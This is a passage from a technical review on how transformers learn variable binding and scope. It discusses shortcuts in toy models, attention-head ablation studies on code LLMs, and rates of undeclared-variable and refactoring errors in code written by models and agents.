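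The average accuracy of 99.9 percent therefore concealed a shortcut, and interventions only on programs that the shortcut can't solve would conceal it too. The same could happen with scope, where a model might have heads that find the right definition in difficult code but still take the first definition in the file where that usually works. Detecting this requires repeating the interventions on ordinary programs, including those where the shortcut gives the right answer. The detailed interventions come from a single trained model, but all six runs went through the early-rule phase.

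### An earlier task with a different shortcut

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) had already seen a shortcut of this sort in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*. They gave models chains of signed assignments in shuffled order, such as `a = +1; b = -a; e = +b`, and asked for the value of every variable. Each variable was assigned exactly once, and the models processed the whole input in both directions.

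Zhang and colleagues identified two kinds of attention that the task needs. Association connects two occurrences of the same name, such as the `a` in `a = +1` and the `a` in `b = -a`. Manipulation moves a value from the right side of an assignment to the left. The model that Wu and colleagues trained needs similar operations, one to find an earlier line by its variable name and another to link the two sides of a line.

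Models trained from scratch learned the last variable in the chain before almost all the others, although the natural method is to work out `a`, then `b`, then `e`. The last variable is easy to identify because it appears only once, and the models may have found its value by counting the minus signs. An even number makes it +1 and an odd number makes it −1. When the training data rewarded this shortcut, the models did worse on variables in the middle of the chain that they had not been trained to predict.

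Network design also mattered. During training, the models received correct answers for only the first six variables in each chain of 12. BERT, a standard transformer of the time, did little better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which suits a task that repeats one step, and it was nearly perfect on the seventh and eighth.

Shortcuts can also make later learning harder. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained both designs on a series of related LEGO tasks, then on one that required combining them. Both failed at first. Training on data that introduced the combinations gradually fixed this for ALBERT but not for BERT, whose initial shortcut had become entrenched. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, however, the shortcut didn't stop the model from learning a general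 method for the remaining programs.

Later theoretical work treats LEGO as a form of state tracking. In the version used in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), the text can also contain answers such as the value of `b`. A model that writes down these answers as it goes needs to follow only one step of the chain at a time, instead of the whole chain in a single pass.

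### Why some networks learn a general method

Li and Webb tested whether the training data or the design of the network determines which kind of solution emerges. In their main task, the network has to continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. After "cup pen pen dog hat", the correct next word is "hat", because the first three words follow the pattern ABB. After "cup pen cup dog hat", it is "dog", because the pattern is ABA.

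A general solution should represent the pattern separately from the words. Researchers tested for this by averaging the activations at the third word over many ABA texts and over many ABB texts, then subtracting one average and adding the other. They measured how often the model switched to the answer that the other pattern requires, which they call the flip rate.

| What varied | Least diverse data | More diverse data |
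|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role, A or B | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Number of distinct tokens | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The first row is the least surprising, because models trained on 200 examples also failed on new ones. In the second, more informative row, models whose training tokens all had fixed roles were still almost perfect on ordinary test texts. But with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, they failed on texts that reversed the roles, because they had learned which tokens tend to be answers rather than how the pattern works.

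For the vocabulary and pattern results, Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95 percent accuracy. With only 50 or 100 distinct tokens, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued well beyond that point. This resembles what Wu and colleagues saw, where the model learned a statistical shortcut first and a general method much later. But a high flip rate doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, because the model may still use it on texts where it works, as the model trained on assignments did.

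A larger model does not necessarily rely less on shortcuts than a smaller one with the same accuracy. With 50 tokens, a network with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96 percent as soon as it became accurate. The standard network, with 86 million parameters, had a flip rate of zero when it became accurate, and it took about 6.5 times as long to develop the general method as to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution.

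The network's design made little difference to the flip rate. Three transformers, each without one feature that might help with symbols, reached between 90 and 100 percent. So did a plain feed-forward network with no attention, though it needed about twice as many steps to learn the task. BERT and ALBERT did differ on LEGO, but those tests used longer chains than the ones with answers in training, whereas the texts here always have the same length. Diverse data may be enough for a network to represent a pattern abstractly, but not to repeat a step more times than it did in training.

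In the binding ID experiment described earlier, the researchers also varied the vocabulary size. Exchanging the tags switched only 23 percent of answers when the vocabulary had five tokens, but nearly all when it was larger. In a network without attention, the exchange switched every answer. Two heads in the transformer's first layer retrieved the tag, and heads in several later layers retrieved the item. However, because each text contained only two pairs, the tag may encode only "first" or "second".

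It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) found three groups of heads in such models. The first turns words into abstract symbols, the second continues the pattern in those symbols, and the third turns the result back into words. The small networks developed only the first group. *In-Context Algebra* gives some independent support for the role of the data. Its transformers solved problems in which the meaning of each symbol changed from one text to the next, and they developed symbolic methods instead of the geometric ones that earlier studies had found for numbers with fixed meanings.

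A name such as `x` can stand for almost anything, which should favour a general method, but programmers tend to name and order definitions in familiar ways, so shortcuts also work. In the assignment programs, letters appear on both sides of the equals sign but digits appear only on the right, and the model still learned to follow chains.

### What a test of scope would add

The programs Wu and colleagues used have no functions, blocks or nested scopes, and every variable is visible from its definition to the end of the program. The model never has to distinguish between two variables with the same name.

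Reassignment is less clear. The grammar in the paper allows a letter to appear on the left of more than one line, but the description of how the team generated the programs leaves open whether this ever happened. None of the printed examples contains a reassignment. If every letter had only one definition, matching names would always find the right line. If some letters had several, the model would also have to choose the right assignment:

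```
a = 1
b = a
a = 2
#b:
```

In Python, `b` is 1, because line 2 copies the value that `a` had at that point. A model that carries values forward should get this right, since the `a` on line 2 can't receive information from line 3. A model that starts from the question and looks up the latest `a` would answer 2.

Even with reassignment, all the lines would write to the same set of variables. Testing scope requires chains in which names match but the variables differ:

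```python
c = 2
b = 8
q = b
def f():
    b = 5
    q = b
    return q
z = q
print(z)
```

This prints 8. If line 8 is `z = f()` instead, the program prints 5.

| Line 8 | Scope rules | Number on line 1 | First definition of each name | Latest definition of each name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `z = q` | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| `z = f()` | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Only the scope rules give the right answer for both versions. A full set of programs would also vary where the function appears in the file, how deeply functions are nested and whether they receive values as arguments. The number on line 1 should be the answer no more often than any other number. Otherwise, the model could learn the same shortcut as before.

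If a model passed, one could examine the names it uses as addresses. The letter is a sufficient address in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, but here the vectors at `b` on lines 3 and 6 would both have the address `q`, one with the value 8 and the other with 5. One could swap the name dimensions of these two vectors and leave the numbers in place. If the addresses contain only the letter, the swap should change nothing, and the model must be choosing between the vectors in some other way. If the addresses also specify the scope, the swap should change the answer for `z = q` from 8 to 5.

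## Attention heads that link a use to its definition

Researchers can also study binding in ordinary code, because a parser can match each use to its definition. They measure how much attention each head sends from uses to their definitions, then switch off the highest-scoring heads to see whether the model gets worse. As a baseline, they switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads. Zhao and Du did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on real Python and JavaScript files.

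### Scoring each head

For a use *u*, let D(*u*) be the set of its definitions, and let A(*u*, *v*) be the share of attention that a head sends from *u* to an earlier token *v*. The head's binding strength is

S = average over all uses *u* of Σ A(*u*, *v*), summed over every *v* in D(*u*)

If a head sends 60 percent of its attention from one use to its definition, and 20 percent from another use, the head has a binding strength of 0.4. Only a few heads in each model had high binding strength, and the pattern was similar in the two languages.

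An earlier paper, *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022), compared attention with program structure and found that the attention of pretrained code models contained some data-flow links, such as the link from a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it. Anand and colleagues later showed that a head can seem to track syntax when it just attends to the next token. Neighbouring tokens in code nearly always have a syntactic relation, and the heads that matched the syntax tree most precisely often worked this way.

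### Removing the top eight heads

To test whether the heads matter, Zhao and Du hid one use of a variable, such as the `b` in `return a + b`, and had the model fill in the name. They then repeated the test without the eight heads with the highest binding strength, and again without eight random heads.

| Model and language | All heads | Without top 8 | Without random 8 | Extra loss from top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
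| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.029 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.041 |

Removing the top heads lowered the score more than removing random ones in all four cases, but Qwen still kept about 96 percent of its Python score. The paper gives a single figure for random heads in each case and no measure of how much it varies. It could vary a good deal, since removing random heads lowered Llama's score by 0.040 in Python and only 0.004 in JavaScript.

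The test also differs from the measurement that selected the heads, which scored each head's binding strength at tokens where the variable's name was already in the input. In the test the name is missing, so a head has no name to match at that position, and the model must predict which variable the programmer intended. The selected heads may still help by linking other uses to their definitions.

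For questions about scope, the larger problem is that the answer is only a name, which different variables can share. Suppose the test hides the `rate` in `g` in the program from the first section. The right answer is `rate` whether the model links that use to the top-level variable or to the parameter of `f`, so the test can't detect confusion between the two.

### Training the same heads

Zhao and Du also fine-tuned the models to strengthen these eight heads. They added a penalty to the usual training loss L_LM:

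L = L_LM + λ Σ max(0, η − (s_def − s_other)), summed over the eight heads

Here s_def is a head's attention score for the definition and s_other is its average score for a sample of other tokens. The penalty is zero once s_def exceeds s_other by the margin η. The table shows how much each kind of training improved the score for filling in names.

| Model and language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharper attention, no definition labels | Zhao and Du's method |
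|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | +0.008 | +0.016 | +0.027 |
| Llama, JavaScript | +0.019 | +0.029 | +0.040 |
| Qwen, Python | +0.003 | +0.013 | +0.019 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | +0.011 | +0.019 | +0.023 |

Zhao and Du's method gained more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The method in the middle column, which only encourages heads to concentrate their attention without specifying where, achieved roughly 60 to 80 percent of that gain. The definition labels therefore seem to account for at most 0.004 to 0.011 of the gain. Part of that may come from Zhao and Du's loss, which also gives identifiers five times the weight of other tokens.

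Zhao and Du labeled the training pairs by treating the first occurrence of a name as its definition and every later occurrence as a use, regardless of scope. In the `rate` program, this rule links the `rate` inside `f` to line 1, although that `rate` refers to the parameter on line 2. Training on these labels therefore rewards the "first definition in the file" shortcut. Zhao and Du don't say whether they also used this rule to calculate the binding strengths. If they did, the top heads may simply be those that attend to the first occurrence of a name.

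Training on one language slightly improved scores on the other. Training on Python raised both models' JavaScript scores by 0.008, and training on JavaScript raised the Python scores by 0.007 for Llama and 0.002 for Qwen. Zhao and Du conclude that the heads follow an abstract form of binding that doesn't depend on the language. Name matching would explain the result equally well, because the first-occurrence rule is identical in Python and JavaScript while their scope rules differ. A version of the method for English also beat ordinary fine-tuning at working out what pronouns refer to, by about 0.03 for each model, which suggests that the method strengthens links to earlier mentions generally.

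### Why models might learn these links late

Zhao and Du also propose a theory of why such heads develop late in training. Local patterns, such as the equals sign after a variable name, are common in code. They suggest that, at first, learning these patterns holds back the learning of longer links.

Near a good solution, the gradient along a direction in weight space is proportional to how sharply the loss curves in that direction. If the loss curves much more along directions that serve syntax than along directions for variables, the syntax directions dominate each update. Zhao and Du found that in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a change of size 0.2 raised the loss by about 1.4 along syntax directions and by less than 0.2 along directions for variables.

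The central formula concerns attention. Let s_def be a head's score for the right definition and s_syn its score for a distracting syntax token, and let A_def be the share of attention that the definition receives. The gradient of the loss with respect to s_def is

∂L/∂s_def = A_def · (∂L/∂A_def − Σₖ Aₖ ∂L/∂Aₖ)

The factor A_def in front means that a token with almost no attention produces almost no signal to attend to it more. When the syntax token takes nearly all the attention,

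A_def ≈ exp(−(s_syn − s_def))

The factor is about 0.14 when the syntax token leads by 2 and less than 0.001 when it leads by 7. The link can form quickly only after the head's preference for the syntax token weakens. This would produce a long plateau followed by a jump, as in the three-phase learning that *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* describes.

The toy experiments used transformers with three or four layers and programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`. In one, the gradients for variable names stayed small at first and then surged. In another, attention moved from syntax tokens to variables at about the time accuracy rose. Most explanations of a sudden jump would predict both of these, so a third experiment, which changed the competition directly, is more informative:

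- Blocking the gradients of syntax tokens made the model learn sooner.
- Removing the syntax markers from the programs also made it learn sooner, though this shortens the programs as well.
- Adding noise to the gradients of variable names made it learn later.

These results support the idea that syntax delays binding in small models, but the reported runs all used the same random seed, and the programs have no nested scopes. The evidence from larger models is mostly observational. In Pythia 1.4B, for instance, heads that attend to the previous variable in a chain formed later and less clearly for code than for English sentences.

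The theory also describes what a finished binding head computes. Its score for a use *i* and an earlier token *j* should be close to

score(*i*, *j*) = (*x*ᵢ · μ_use)(μ_def · *x*ⱼ)

where μ_use and μ_def are fixed directions that stand for "use" and "definition". Zhao and Du show one head in Qwen whose matrix nearly has this form. But a head that had exactly this form could not match names. The second factor doesn't depend on the use, so apart from any effect of position, a use of `rate` and a use of `fee` would rank all earlier tokens in the same order (or in exactly opposite orders). The head could find definitions in general, but something else would have to select the right variable.

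### A head that only matches names

Both small and large transformers contain attention heads that respond to repetition. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes duplicate heads, which attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that an induction head instead attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, so after "A B … A" it predicts B. A duplicate head would have a high binding strength on most code, because the first occurrence of a name is usually its definition.

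The `rate` program separates such a head from one that follows scope:

```python
rate = 3
def f(rate):
    return rate + 1
def g():
    return rate
```

The table gives the binding strength of four imaginary heads over the two uses, on lines 3 and 5, with the correct definitions as labels. In the second version, the parameter and its use are named `amount`.

| The head attends to | Line 3 | Line 5 | Score, shared name | Score, `amount` version |
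|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition that scope selects | Line 2 | Line 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first copy of the name | Line 1 | Line 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The latest copy of the name | Line 2 | Line 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All earlier copies equally | Lines 1, 2 | Lines 1, 2, 3 | 0.42 | 1 |

All four heads look perfect when every variable has its own name. Shadowing is uncommon, so an average over ordinary files would hide the differences between them. A better score would use only shadowed names and subtract the attention on the wrong definition from the attention on the right one. The closure pair, in which `g` is either inside `f` or after it, is an even stricter test. When `g` moves out of `f`, a head that follows scope should shift its attention from the parameter to line 1, while the heads that take the first or latest copy should not shift theirs.

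Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows that selecting heads by their attention can be misleading. Each text in the binding task gives the cities where two people live, then a question about one of them. Xu selected five heads in each model that attended to the right city, then measured accuracy after removing those heads, random heads from the same layers, or heads that attend to the previous token. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

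| Model | Accuracy | Selected heads off | Random heads off | Previous-token heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0% | +37.4 | −7.6 | −5.8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0% | −26.6 | +6.0 | −32.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0% | −9.2 | about −6 | −37.6 |

Pythia performed much better without the selected heads. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text, and all five attended almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one. When Xu excluded heads that mainly attended to the first token and selected five new ones, removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. Three of the new heads were induction heads and one was a duplicate-token head, so heads that respond to repetition can support simple binding. In OLMo, the same filter discarded the useful heads, so Xu recommends removing each selected head separately.

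The heads that Zhao and Du studied did at least support the task as a group. But Zhao and Du compared them with random heads, not with other heads that respond to repeated names, so the results don't show whether a high binding strength identifies anything more specific than a response to repeated names.

### What a small loss can mean

The small losses in Zhao and Du's test don't prove that the heads are unimportant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that other components can hide part of a component's effect. They asked four models whether statements were true, and adjusted the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer. The contribution of a later component *r* followed a straight line:

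E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

At λ = 1 the important neurons behave normally, and at λ = 0 they no longer distinguish true from false. If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it pushes against those neurons even in the unmodified model. Of the 81 later components the team examined, 52 were counterweights.

Suppose binding heads add 5 to the score of the right name and another component responds by subtracting 2. Removing the heads removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3 and the heads look less important than they are. Nobody has measured this for variable names. There is similar evidence from translation, where *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that a head's average attention to a relation does not always match the model's performance, which suggests that other heads can perform the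 same function.

The number of heads removed also matters. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on real Java files. They treated each head's attention map as an image, trained a vision model to reconstruct hidden parts of it, and grouped similar maps. A classifier then used these groups to predict whether StarCoder2's output was correct.

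When Katzy and colleagues switched off a few of the heads that most influenced the classifier, the 15-billion-parameter model gained a net 271 correct answers out of 2,000 at predicting line endings. Switching off hundreds made it lose every correct answer. They suggest that several circuits compete to produce an answer, so removing a few heads can resolve the competition, and that accuracy collapses when the last circuit fails. A single test with eight heads could therefore show a gain, a collapse or anything in between.

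Their method is useful for surveying thousands of heads, but it reveals little about names. For hidden identifiers, the classifier was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, about the same as for random stretches of code. Guessing would give 50 percent. One likely reason is that the method groups attention maps by overall shape and ignores where the lines in them fall, so it may not distinguish a head that attends to line 1 of the code from one that attends to line 2.

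### Choosing heads by their effect

An earlier study avoided attention scores altogether. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the components of LLaMA 13B that fetch a variable's value in short arithmetic problems with variables `x` and `y`. They specified how the right components should behave when one copies in their activations from another problem:

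- If `x` has a different value in the other problem, the answer should change to that problem's answer.
- If only the operation differs, such as minus instead of plus, the answer should stay the same.

The team gave each of the model's 1,640 attention heads and feed-forward layers a weight between 0 and 1, and trained the weights to meet both conditions with as few components as possible. This left nine heads and one feed-forward layer. On new problems, the answer changed in 84 percent of the cases where it should have and stayed the same in 82 percent of the cases where it should have. The same components also worked for multiplication, which was not in the training problems.

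The second condition was essential. Without it, the search selected ten late feed-forward layers. Copying their activations changed the answer in 93 percent of the first kind of case but preserved it in only 11 percent of the second. These layers probably carried the finished result rather than the value of `x`. With both conditions, the search found mostly heads in the middle of the model.

The problems have no scopes or repeated names, and the team scored only the first digit of each answer. They also changed only what each component adds at the last token, so the search could not find heads that resolve a name at an earlier token. The approach would still suit the study of scope well, because one could add a condition about a hidden variable. In the `rate` program, changing the value on line 1 should change the answer for `g()`, but changing the argument of `f` should not. Components that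 copy a value from any variable called `rate` would fail the second condition.

### Moving a head's output to another program

Even a head that the model needs may not carry the information researchers attribute to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compares four kinds of evidence about a head:

| Evidence | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the head harms the task |
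| Decodability | A probe can read task information from its output |
| Repair | Restoring its original output in the same text undoes the harm |
| Transfer | Moving its output to another text changes the task the model performs |

Quirke tested heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. One head in Qwen2.5 7B looked like a good candidate for choosing between adding and subtracting times. Removing a set of five heads that included this one clearly hurt performance on these problems, and restoring its output from the original text repaired 82 percent of the damage.

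Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both problems required the same operation. The head had therefore carried something general about the text rather than the instruction to add. No head that Quirke put through this transfer test passed cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none involved code. Its positive controls worked only in limited settings, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that a head lacks the information.

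Zhao and Du's ablations provide evidence of the first kind. To test transfer, one could repeat the swap that the section on probes proposed between the two closure programs, but copy only the binding heads' outputs at `return rate`. Quirke's results suggest adding a control in which the source program puts `g` inside a different function that has no `rate` of its own. If the answer changes there too, the heads carried information about the layout of the code and not about which variable `rate` refers to.

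## Scope errors in code that models write

When a model writes code, it can make a scope error by using a variable that the program never declares or by using the wrong variable. Compilers catch undeclared variables, so there is good data on them. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 programs, written by seven models in C++, Java, C and Rust, that failed to compile or crashed. Undeclared variables made up 3.8 to 15.7 percent of the compilation errors, depending on the language. The study left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so it would have missed most cases where a model used the wrong variable.

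### Six ways to get a name wrong

Each of these Python examples is a separate program.

```python
# Undefined name: nothing defines tax
def price(net):
    return net * (1 + tax)

# Use outside the variable's scope: rows exists only inside load
def load():
    rows = [1, 2]
print(len(rows))

# Use before assignment: the assignment makes count local to add
count = 0
def add():
    count = count + 1

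# Accidental shadowing: the last line creates a second limit
limit = 10
def set_limit(n):
    limit = n

# Wrong variable, although it is in scope
def area(width, height):
    return width * width

# Incomplete rename: the parameter used to be called rate
rate = 3
def f(amount):
    return rate + 1
```

Python's parser accepts all six, because the grammar doesn't depend on which names exist. A linter, which looks for likely mistakes without running the code, catches some of them. So does a type checker, which checks whether each value has a suitable type.

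| Error | Linter | Type checker | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | Reports it | Reports it | Stops with an error |
| Use outside the scope | Reports it | Reports it | Stops with an error |
| Use before assignment | Reports this example | Depends on the tool | Stops with an error |
| Accidental shadowing | Warns that the inner `limit` is unused | Silent | Leaves the outer `limit` at 10 |
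| Wrong variable in scope | Usually silent | Silent unless the types differ | Gives a wrong area |
| Incomplete rename | Silent, because another `rate` exists | Silent | `f(10)` returns 4 instead of 11 |

Shadowing, a wrong variable and an incomplete rename are harder to catch because the program can run to the end. Even the linter's warning about `limit` disappears if `set_limit` also prints the variable. Tests can miss these errors too. For example, `area(3, 3)` returns 9 with or without the mistake. The incomplete rename would be easy to find if the file had no other `rate`, because the old name would then be undefined.

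### Undeclared variables in four languages

Nogueira and colleagues examined programs that models wrote, without help from a compiler or an editor, to solve 1,651 programming-contest problems. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into categories. Its labels for compilation errors exactly matched those of human experts in 84 to 91 percent of a sample, depending on the language. The table gives the number of each error and its share of the compilation errors in that language.

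| Language | Undeclared variable | Undeclared function | Missing import |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 410 (6.1%) | 454 (6.8%) | 3,795 (56.6%) |
| Java | 566 (15.7%) | 64 (1.8%) | 292 (8.1%) |
| C | 713 (10.4%) | 1,150 (16.8%) | 2,432 (35.5%) |
| Rust | 490 (3.8%) | 177 (1.4%) | 2,656 (20.5%) |

Java and Rust have similar counts of undeclared-variable errors, but these errors make up about four times as large a share of the Java total because Rust's strict compiler finds many more errors of other kinds. Each model wrote 8,255 programs per language, so if the counts cover only first attempts, between 0.7 and 1.2 percent of all programs used an undeclared variable.

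The differences between models are much larger. In C++, Qwen2.5 14B used undeclared variables in 160 programs, and a version specialised in code did so in 40. The count was 11 for GPT-4.1-mini, 3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 1 for GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI. These counts show frequent mistakes only in the smaller models, although Nogueira and colleagues conclude that all the models frequently make basic mistakes. They didn't test the newest frontier models, which probably make very few such errors in programs this short.

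Undeclared variables rose from 4.4 percent of compilation errors on the easiest problems to 9.1 percent at the third of four difficulty levels. The researchers attribute the increase to longer programs with more variables to keep track of.

Nogueira and colleagues also showed most of the models their errors and let them try again. When the error was an undeclared variable, it remained in 23.6 percent of cases. In 71.0 percent it disappeared but the program still failed its tests, and in 5.3 percent the program passed. When the error was a missing import, the program passed in 12.4 percent of cases. They suggest that repairing a variable requires reasoning about how the rest of the code uses it, whereas adding an import takes one line. The difference may also arise because undeclared variables are relatively more common on hard problems, where the rest of the program is more likely to be wrong.

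The category of undeclared variables combines two mistakes, which is its main weakness as evidence about scope. The variable may appear nowhere else, or it may have been declared inside a block that has already closed. Only the second mistake is clearly about scope, and the study has no separate figure for it.

### Agents that rename and refactor

Many code editors have a rename command that follows the language's scope rules to change a name consistently. For larger changes, someone must also decide which other names to change, and developers increasingly give this work to agents.

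Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, studied such changes in Java projects. In one, the developers of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, replaced the term "join hint" with "query hint". They renamed 24 classes, methods, fields and variables, which affected 39 files, but kept public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 renamed 6 of the 24 and updated 4 of the 39 files. On ten other changes to Flink, where it could also use an editor's rename command, it made 27 percent of the developers' renames, and only 21 percent of its renames matched theirs.

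The team then compared several tools on 157 sets of renames made after May 2025. Precision is the share of a tool's renames that the developers also made, and recall is the share of the developers' renames that the tool found.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 73% |
| OpenCode with Qwen3.6 | 25% | 71% |
| OpenCode with o4-mini | 10% | 43% |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45% | 53% |

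CoRenameAgent is the team's own system. A simulated developer accepted or rejected each rename it proposed, which gave it information that the other agents didn't have.

These scores mostly measure judgement about related names. An agent gets a lower score for renaming an extra variable, even if it changes every use and the program still works. The developers' choices are also an imperfect standard, since one developer in the team's survey admitted leaving the old name in a few places. Still, some errors suggest that an agent treated names as plain text. For example, OpenCode with o4-mini ran a script that replaced `doc` with `document` throughout a project, making over 3,700 unnecessary renames.

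When GPT-4o-mini edited the code directly, between 45 and 92 percent of the files it changed no longer compiled, depending on the project. It had access to only one file at a time, so it may have resolved the names in that file correctly and still broken references to other files. CoRenameAgent avoids this problem by choosing the names and having the editor make the changes. The editor also blocks any rename that would make one variable shadow another. Bellur and colleagues report no compilation errors from the editor's changes.

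Agents also tend to stop too early in large refactorings, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour. In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 170 refactorings from real projects in seven languages. The original developers had changed an average of 11.5 files and about 262 lines per refactoring. GPT-5.2 completed the most, at 41.2 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 38.8 percent.

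To see what went wrong, the team compared the number of files changed by two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, with the number the developers had changed. The numbers were close for changes to about five files or fewer. For larger changes, the agents often edited the central files correctly but failed to update other calls, configuration files and test data. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful ones, because the agents kept making edits and then undoing them.

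An unchanged call in a distant file makes a refactoring incomplete, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood which definition the call refers to, because the agent may never have opened the file. GPT-5.2's results also suggest a cause other than name resolution. It completed only 21.8 percent of the tasks with a simpler set of tools, and its ability to resolve names can't have changed between the two tests. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute the failures to difficulty keeping to a plan across many files.

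### What earlier studies counted

Ding, Kumar and colleagues published the first large set of figures for Python in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023). They had CodeGen models write the bodies of 100,000 functions from public repositories, ten times each. They then ran the linter Pyflakes on the code with and without what the model wrote, and counted only the new errors.

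About 4.3 to 4.5 percent of the completions contained an undefined name, with almost no improvement from the smallest model (350 million parameters) to the largest (16 billion). The larger models used fewer undefined variables but more undefined functions. An undefined function isn't necessarily a failure, because the test ended with the function body and the file could still define the function later, as in one example where the model's code calls `factorial`. Uses before assignment were much rarer and fell from 0.095 to 0.047 percent as model size increased.

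Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, had experts sort the errors of seven models on three sets of Python problems. One category covered variables and functions that the program never defined. On 600 contest and interview problems, these errors occurred in 0.5 percent of GPT-4's programs and 3.3 percent of Phi-3's. A typical case was `return result % MOD` in a program that never defined `MOD`, a constant that many contest solutions define at the top. Using the wrong variable from those in scope would have counted as a logic error, by far the largest category for most of the models.

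| Year of study | Model | What the study counted | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CodeGen 350M | Undefined names, Python | 4.5% |
| 2023 | CodeGen 16B | Undefined names, Python | 4.3% |
| 2024 | Phi-3 | Missing definitions, Python | 3.3% |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Missing definitions, Python | 2.2% |
| 2024 | Claude 3 | Missing definitions, Python | 1.8% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | Missing definitions, Python | 0.5% |
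| 2026 | Qwen2.5 14B | Undeclared variables, C++ | about 1.9% |
| 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | Undeclared variables, C++ | about 0.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-oss 120B | Undeclared variables, C++ | about 0.01% |

The 2026 figures again depend on the assumption that the counts cover first attempts. The rows differ in language, task and definition, so they don't form a trend. But in the two later studies, the strongest models clearly make fewer of these errors than the weakest.

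Ding and colleagues also found that completions tend to repeat the kinds of errors already in the code. If the code before the function contained an undefined name, 26.3 percent of the 2-billion-parameter model's completions added another, 7.8 times the rate for other files. The corresponding ratios were about 109 for using a variable before assignment and 215 for a formatting mistake in strings.

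They suggest that the model imitates the errors in its input. That is plausible, but the comparison is between different files, and some files contain such errors deliberately. The paper's example of a use before assignment comes from a file that tests whether a linter detects this error. According to its description, the function to be completed "doesn't use nonlocal", the keyword that would have prevented the error. The model wrote the faulty line and added a comment naming the error, so it had probably understood the file quite well. To measure imitation, one would have to insert an error into ordinary files and compare the completions with and without it.

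Errors in the input explain few of the errors in the output. Of the completions that used a variable before assigning it, 99 percent followed code without that error.

### The variable that worked under another name

In *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and Zhu (2025) use several language-model agents to extend XLB, a Python library for simulating fluids. The simulations need a parameter called `omega`, the reciprocal of a relaxation time. The agents repeatedly used `omega` before defining it, or gave it a value of the wrong type. Adding the rule "The variable omega must be provided" to the agents' instructions didn't help, but renaming the variable to `freq_val` solved the problem.

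The researchers offer two possible explanations:

- The name `omega` appears so often in XLB that the agents may have taken it for a global variable, although it is local. This would be a mistake about scope.
- The models may have learned from public code in which `omega` has no assignment of its own, for example because a function receives it as an argument. This would be a habit attached to the name.

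Because only the name changed, its spelling must have affected the agents' output. Whether the result also shows an effect on their understanding of scope depends on where the team renamed the variable. If they renamed it throughout the library, `freq_val` would appear there as often as `omega` had. Under the first explanation, the errors should then have continued, so their disappearance would favour the second. If the existing code kept `omega` and only the new code used `freq_val`, both explanations would fit.

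Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the error occurred before and after the change. A useful control would be to give the variable another name common in physics code, such as `alpha`, and count the errors over many runs.

The same agents kept importing a class called `PeriodicBC`, which XLB doesn't have. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models knew the name from other simulation libraries. Forbidding the import didn't work, so the researchers added an empty class with that name to XLB. The mistake was about what the library contains, and no scope rule could have corrected it.

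### Finding errors in existing code

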